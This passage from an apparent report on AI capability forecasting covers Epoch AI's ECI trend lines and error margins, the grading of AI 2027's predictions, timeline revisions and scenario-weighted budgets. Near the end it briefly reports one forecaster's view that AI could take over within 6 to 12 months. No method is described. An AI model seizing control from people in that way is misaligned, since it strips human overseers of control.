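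A successful ban on distillation would therefore probably delay imitators once, without much changing their rate of progress. Suppose distillation cuts the compute a developer needs by two thirds, and its effective compute grows tenfold a year. Without distillation, the developer would need three times as much compute, which would take ln 3 / ln 10 years, or nearly six months, to gain. That delay would roughly double the present open-weight lag. Withholding the best models from the public might prevent distillation more reliably than terms of use forbidding it, because rivals must be able to query a model to distil it.

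### Is the frontier concentrating instead?

An opposing view is that the market only looks divided, because the cost of computing power is leaving the frontier to a few firms. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that better ideas can make up for a gap that large, since the richer companies also have talented researchers and can copy their rivals' published methods.

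Cheap training runs are weaker evidence against a divided market than they seem. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts the training cost of DeepSeek-V3 at $5.4 million and that of GPT-4.5 at $340 million, yet their ECI scores are only 4.5 points apart. But these figures leave out experiments, which use most of a developer's computing power. Entry has also been concentrated among open-weight developers, whose number on OpenRouter rose to 75 between April and December 2025, while the number of developers with closed models stayed at 10. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind.

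The market has become less concentrated by sales. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8. The estimate relies on indirect measures of market share because the paper had no data on sales volumes.

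A few firms compete to make the best model, while dozens sell capabilities that were new last year. The price of an older capability is easier to forecast because it no longer depends on any one seller, but one firm's decision still matters a great deal at the frontier. The 51-day interval between releases comes from OpenAI and Anthropic together. If each made half of those releases and Anthropic stopped, the interval would double to 102 days and the average improvement per release would grow from 2 ECI points to 4, unless Google or another company filled the gap.

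## How are near-term forecasts built, and how well have they done?

Forecasters usually fit a simple curve to recent results, extend it, and put a margin of error around it. This has worked fairly well for general capability over several months, though in November 2026 the best model scored at the very top of the margin. Forecasts of particular quantities have been both too high and too low. In 2025 forecasters expected too much progress on a popular programming benchmark and too little revenue for AI companies. In 2026 they underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research.

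### Extending a line

A forecaster chooses a measure, a starting date and a curve, fits the curve to past data, and works out how far from it the next result might fall. The last step is to translate the answer into something a user cares about, such as the chance that a model can do a job or the cost of getting it done. A forecast that Epoch AI made in September 2026 is a good example because anyone can download the data and check the arithmetic:

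| Step | Epoch AI's choice |
|---|---|
| Measure | The ECI, with scores as they stood on 1 September 2026 |
| Starting date | 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out |
| Data | The 13 reasoning models that set a record on release |
| Curve | A straight line |
| Forecast for 3 December 2026 | 168.8 |
| 90% interval | 165.2 to 175.0 |

The forecast depends heavily on which models are included. Epoch AI's separate line for models without reasoning, extended to the same day, gives only about 147. A forecaster who kept using that line after September 2024 would have been 22 points below the reasoning line by December 2026, a gap of more than a year and a half of progress at the newer pace.

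Once the new trend was under way, a straight line did quite well. A line through the seven reasoning records up to October 2025 gives 160.1 for 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5, so a forecast made eight months ahead would have predicted that score about two months late. This test is slightly easier than real forecasting, because it uses the models' September 2026 scores rather than those available in October 2025.

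### Where the margin comes from

The interval combines two kinds of uncertainty. One is in the scores themselves. Epoch AI recalculated the index on 500 resampled versions of its data and fitted a new line each time. The other is scatter, since even perfectly measured models would land a little above or below any line. The formula is

F(x | t) = (1/500) × the sum over all versions d of F_d((x − a_d − b_d t) / s_d)

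F(x | t) is the probability that a record-setting model released at time t scores x or less. In version d of the data, a_d and b_d are the line's starting level and slope, and s_d is the typical distance between a model's score and the line. F_d is Student's t distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails that suits small samples. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The central scores typically fall about 1.2 points from the line. That scatter alone would give an interval of about 2 points either way. The published interval is more than twice as wide, so most of its width comes from uncertainty about the scores. It also extends further up (6.2 points) than down (3.6), probably in part because of o1-mini, the model at the start of the line. o1-mini's score could plausibly be 3.7 points lower but only 1.4 points higher, and a lower start makes the line steeper.

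The calculation leaves out the uncertainty in fitting a line to only 13 points. Including it would widen the margin for scatter from 2 points to about 2.6, by the standard formula. More seriously, all 500 versions assume the straight-line trend continues, so the interval makes no allowance for a trend break after June 2026. The true chance of the outcome landing inside it was therefore probably below 90%.

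### How the autumn releases compared

Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gives the scores of the next models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 on 23 October, when the line was at 167.2. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That day the line was at 168.0 and the top of the interval was 174.05. If Epoch AI's probabilities were right, a record-setting model should score that high only about one time in twenty. Fable 5.2 was also 5 points above the central forecast for 3 December, which is more than four months of progress at 14 points a year, but it was still inside that day's interval.

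The scale changed while the forecast was running, so the check is less reliable than it looks. Lee gave Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October, their scores were 169 and 166. Astra's 3-point revision is as large as 11 weeks of progress.

Epoch AI then changed its statistical method on 4 November, a week before it reported Fable 5.2's record. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better estimates of uncertainty as the main reason for the change. Epoch AI's *Methodology* keeps the same two anchor models, but Fable 5.2 is 24 points above the higher one, GPT-5. If the new method stretched distances above GPT-5 by 10%, a model that would have scored 172 in September would now score 174. A fair test would refit the September line on the new scale. Forecasters can avoid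 this problem by stating in advance which version of a measure will settle the forecast, or by predicting the result on one fixed set of tasks.

### From points to tasks

The index's logistic formula turns a forecast in points into expected test scores. Take two invented tests with a difficulty of 170, one as steep as the ARC-AGI puzzles and the other as shallow as WeirdML:

| Point in the December forecast | ECI | Score on the steep test | Score on the shallow test |
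|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the interval | 165.2 | 27% | 41% |
| Central forecast | 168.8 | 44% | 48% |
| Top of the interval | 175.0 | 74% | 60% |

The same forecast is therefore fairly precise about one test and nearly useless for the other. It is also vague when converted to working time. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a rate of 5 points per doubling of the time horizon. If that rate still holds, the interval covers almost a fourfold range of time horizons.

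A general score can also hide differences between kinds of work. In Lee's figures, Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. A firm that buys AI for programming should extrapolate from the software scores, even though there are fewer of them.

Difficulty matters just as much within a single activity. Mantell and Stewart describe tests on the video game Slay the Spire, where leading models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic level in six months. Astra won 98% of games at the basic level but 17% at the hardest.

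Performance in actual jobs is even harder to infer from the index. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with roughly the information a new employee would get. The models did best at coding and data analysis and fell short on designing experiments and interpreting results. None reliably met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with the two models that now top the index, and neither met the standard for an employee. A forecaster who predicted the 174 exactly still would not have known whether Epoch AI could hand this work over to the models.

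### What forecasters got wrong

Many predictions about AI are too vague to grade. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *AI 2027*, a scenario for 2025 to 2027 with figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), later graded the figures for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

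Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, which gave them some choice of method. They averaged over categories of prediction, which gives a pace of 65%. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. But they preferred the least flattering of these figures, and they published every prediction with its outcome. Their scenario showed the year they thought most likely, 2027, while their median dates were later, so a pace somewhat below 100% is roughly what they should have expected.

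One result from their April 2025 model shows why forecasters should keep careful records. METR's 80% time horizon for coding grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error. The forecast therefore looks excellent or poor depending on which curve it is judged by.

They also cite a public survey in which people forecast AI results for 2025. The respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, as the scenario did. The typical forecast was that the best model would fail 12% of the problems by the end of the year, but it failed 19%. The respondents underestimated revenue by about a factor of two.

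Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen good arguments for a jump in 2025 as developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. According to Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, this might have meant a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. He estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress sped up without a jump, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 8 hours only about six months after the August date.

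| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Combined revenue of leading AI companies, 2025 (survey) | | About twice the forecast | Too slow |
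| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 (Christiano) | 8% chance | It happened | Too slow |
| Best ECI score, mid-November 2026 (Epoch AI) | 168 | 174 | Too slow |

Models already scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, near the top of the percentage scale, where gains level off. Revenue has no such ceiling and had been multiplying, so a modest error in the growth rate becomes a large error in dollars. In these cases, forecasts for mathematics and the general index predicted progress that was too slow. But these are a handful of questions, several from the same few people, and that is far too little evidence to justify multiplying every new forecast by a correction factor.

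### A year of changing dates

Longer-range forecasts changed a great deal in 2026, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, explained each change. Its main milestone was at first the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *AI 2027* had put full automation of coding at the start of 2027. The group released a rebuilt model on 31 December 2025, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on it, then had later medians of late 2029 and early 2032 respectively. Both had also lowered their estimates of how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025, and a smaller speedup generally means later dates.

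By April 2026 the forecast dates had started moving earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. They had switched to METR's newer task collection, added three recent models, and shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

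A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters. Suppose the 80% horizon was 1 hour in February 2026, roughly the figure for Opus 4.6, and a year of work is 2,000 hours:

| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Doublings | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 69 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 50 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 11.0 | 44 months |

Shortening the doubling time by six weeks brings the date forward by 19 months, while cutting the requirement for an Automated Coder to a third brings it forward by only another 6 months. People can therefore disagree that much about the requirement and still give similar dates. The project's own model gives earlier dates than this calculation because progress in that model speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

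An update in August added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, but the dates hardly changed. They moved much earlier on 10 November, and the largest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days before. Lifland and colleagues now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028.

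They reached 2027 by several routes:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
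| Their main model, keeping only the simulated runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods draw on overlapping data. Most rely on one company's recent pace, on what its staff say about their own productivity, or on both. If METR's estimate for Anthropic turned out to be much too high, several of these dates would shift together.

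The earliest date is also weak because it comes only from runs that match an acceleration this large, which the main model had made look very unlikely. It therefore relies on the model where the model had just failed. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller acceleration in May, the predicted dates became later, so the result depends on how much of the recent past the runs have to reproduce.

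Other people also revised their forecasts in response to the same news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, who had long argued that takeoff would be gradual, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes many sceptics. Because so many forecasts changed in response to one report, the number of forecasters who agree adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

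### Allowing for a break

An interval around one line cannot cover a change of slope, so a forecaster can write down several slopes and give each a probability. Suppose the next year brings 14 ECI points with a probability of 70%, 28 points with 20%, and 6 points with 10%. These weights are purely illustrative. The average gain is

0.7 × 14 + 0.2 × 28 + 0.1 × 6 = 16

This is close to the plain trend and hides everything a planner needs. Starting from Fable 5.2's 174, the scenarios lead to very different results on an invented test with a difficulty of 190 and a steep slope of 0.21:

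| Gain in a year | Weight | ECI after a year | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 10% | 180 | 11% |
| 14 points | 70% | 188 | 40% |
| 28 points | 20% | 202 | 93% |

A model with the average gain would score 190 on the index and 50% on the test, but none of the scenarios produces that result. A firm that needs 80% has a one-in-five chance of getting it within the year. That probability is more useful to the firm than the average, and a forecast that used only the central slope would leave it out. If Fable 5.2 was a lucky high point, all three paths should start about 5 points lower.

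New results should change the weights. Suppose someone had held these weights in June 2026, when the line stood at 162. Slopes of 6, 14 and 28 points a year would have taken it to about 164.5, 168 and 174 by the time Fable 5.2 was released. Assume too that scores are normally distributed around each path, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, which matches the upper half of Epoch AI's interval. By Bayes' rule, a score of 174 then raises the weight on 28 points a year from 20% to about 52% and cuts the weight on 14 from 70% to 47%.

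But if 3 of those points came from the change of method and other revisions to the scale, the comparable score is 171. The weights then barely move, to 23% on the fast path and 74% on the central one. This forecaster should find out how the new method affected the scores before concluding that the trend has broken. Even if the 174 is accurate, it might reflect a one-time jump in level, which none of the three slopes describes.

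Evidence about inputs can also help set the weights. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which gives no reason to expect a slowdown from a lack of processors. Deliberate delays, such as Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models, are a better reason to keep some weight on the slow path, at least for models the public can use.

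### A two-year budget

Budgets need the same treatment, with separate lines for work of fixed quality and for work that always goes to the newest model. Suppose a firm spends $1,000 a month on each and the number of tasks stays the same. The weights and the growth rates for the newest models are again illustrative, while the price declines for fixed quality come from the range of published estimates:

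| Scenario | Weight | Fixed-quality cost, each year | Newest-model cost, each year | Fixed quality, two-year total | Newest models, two-year total | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 70% | Falls 5-fold | Doubles | $7,600 | $50,500 | $58,100 |
| Fast | 20% | Falls 10-fold | Triples | $5,700 | $83,400 | $89,100 |
| Slow | 10% | Falls 1.7-fold | Stays flat | $15,100 | $24,000 | $39,100 |
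| Weighted average | | | | $8,000 | $54,400 | $62,400 |

Two years at today's rate of spending would cost $48,000. The average budget is 30% higher, even though the price of any fixed level of performance falls in every scenario. A manager who had heard that AI gets five times cheaper every year, and applied this to both lines, would have set aside only about $15,300.

Nearly all the uncertainty is in the newest-model line, which ranges from $24,000 to $83,400. The firm can control part of this uncertainty by deciding in advance which jobs need the newest model and capping spending on the rest. The fixed-quality line has a smaller range, but its total depends on how quickly the firm switches to cheaper models. If prices fall fivefold a year and the firm switches only once, after twelve months, it pays $12,000 in the first year and $2,400 in the second. The total of $14,400 is almost twice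 the central estimate.
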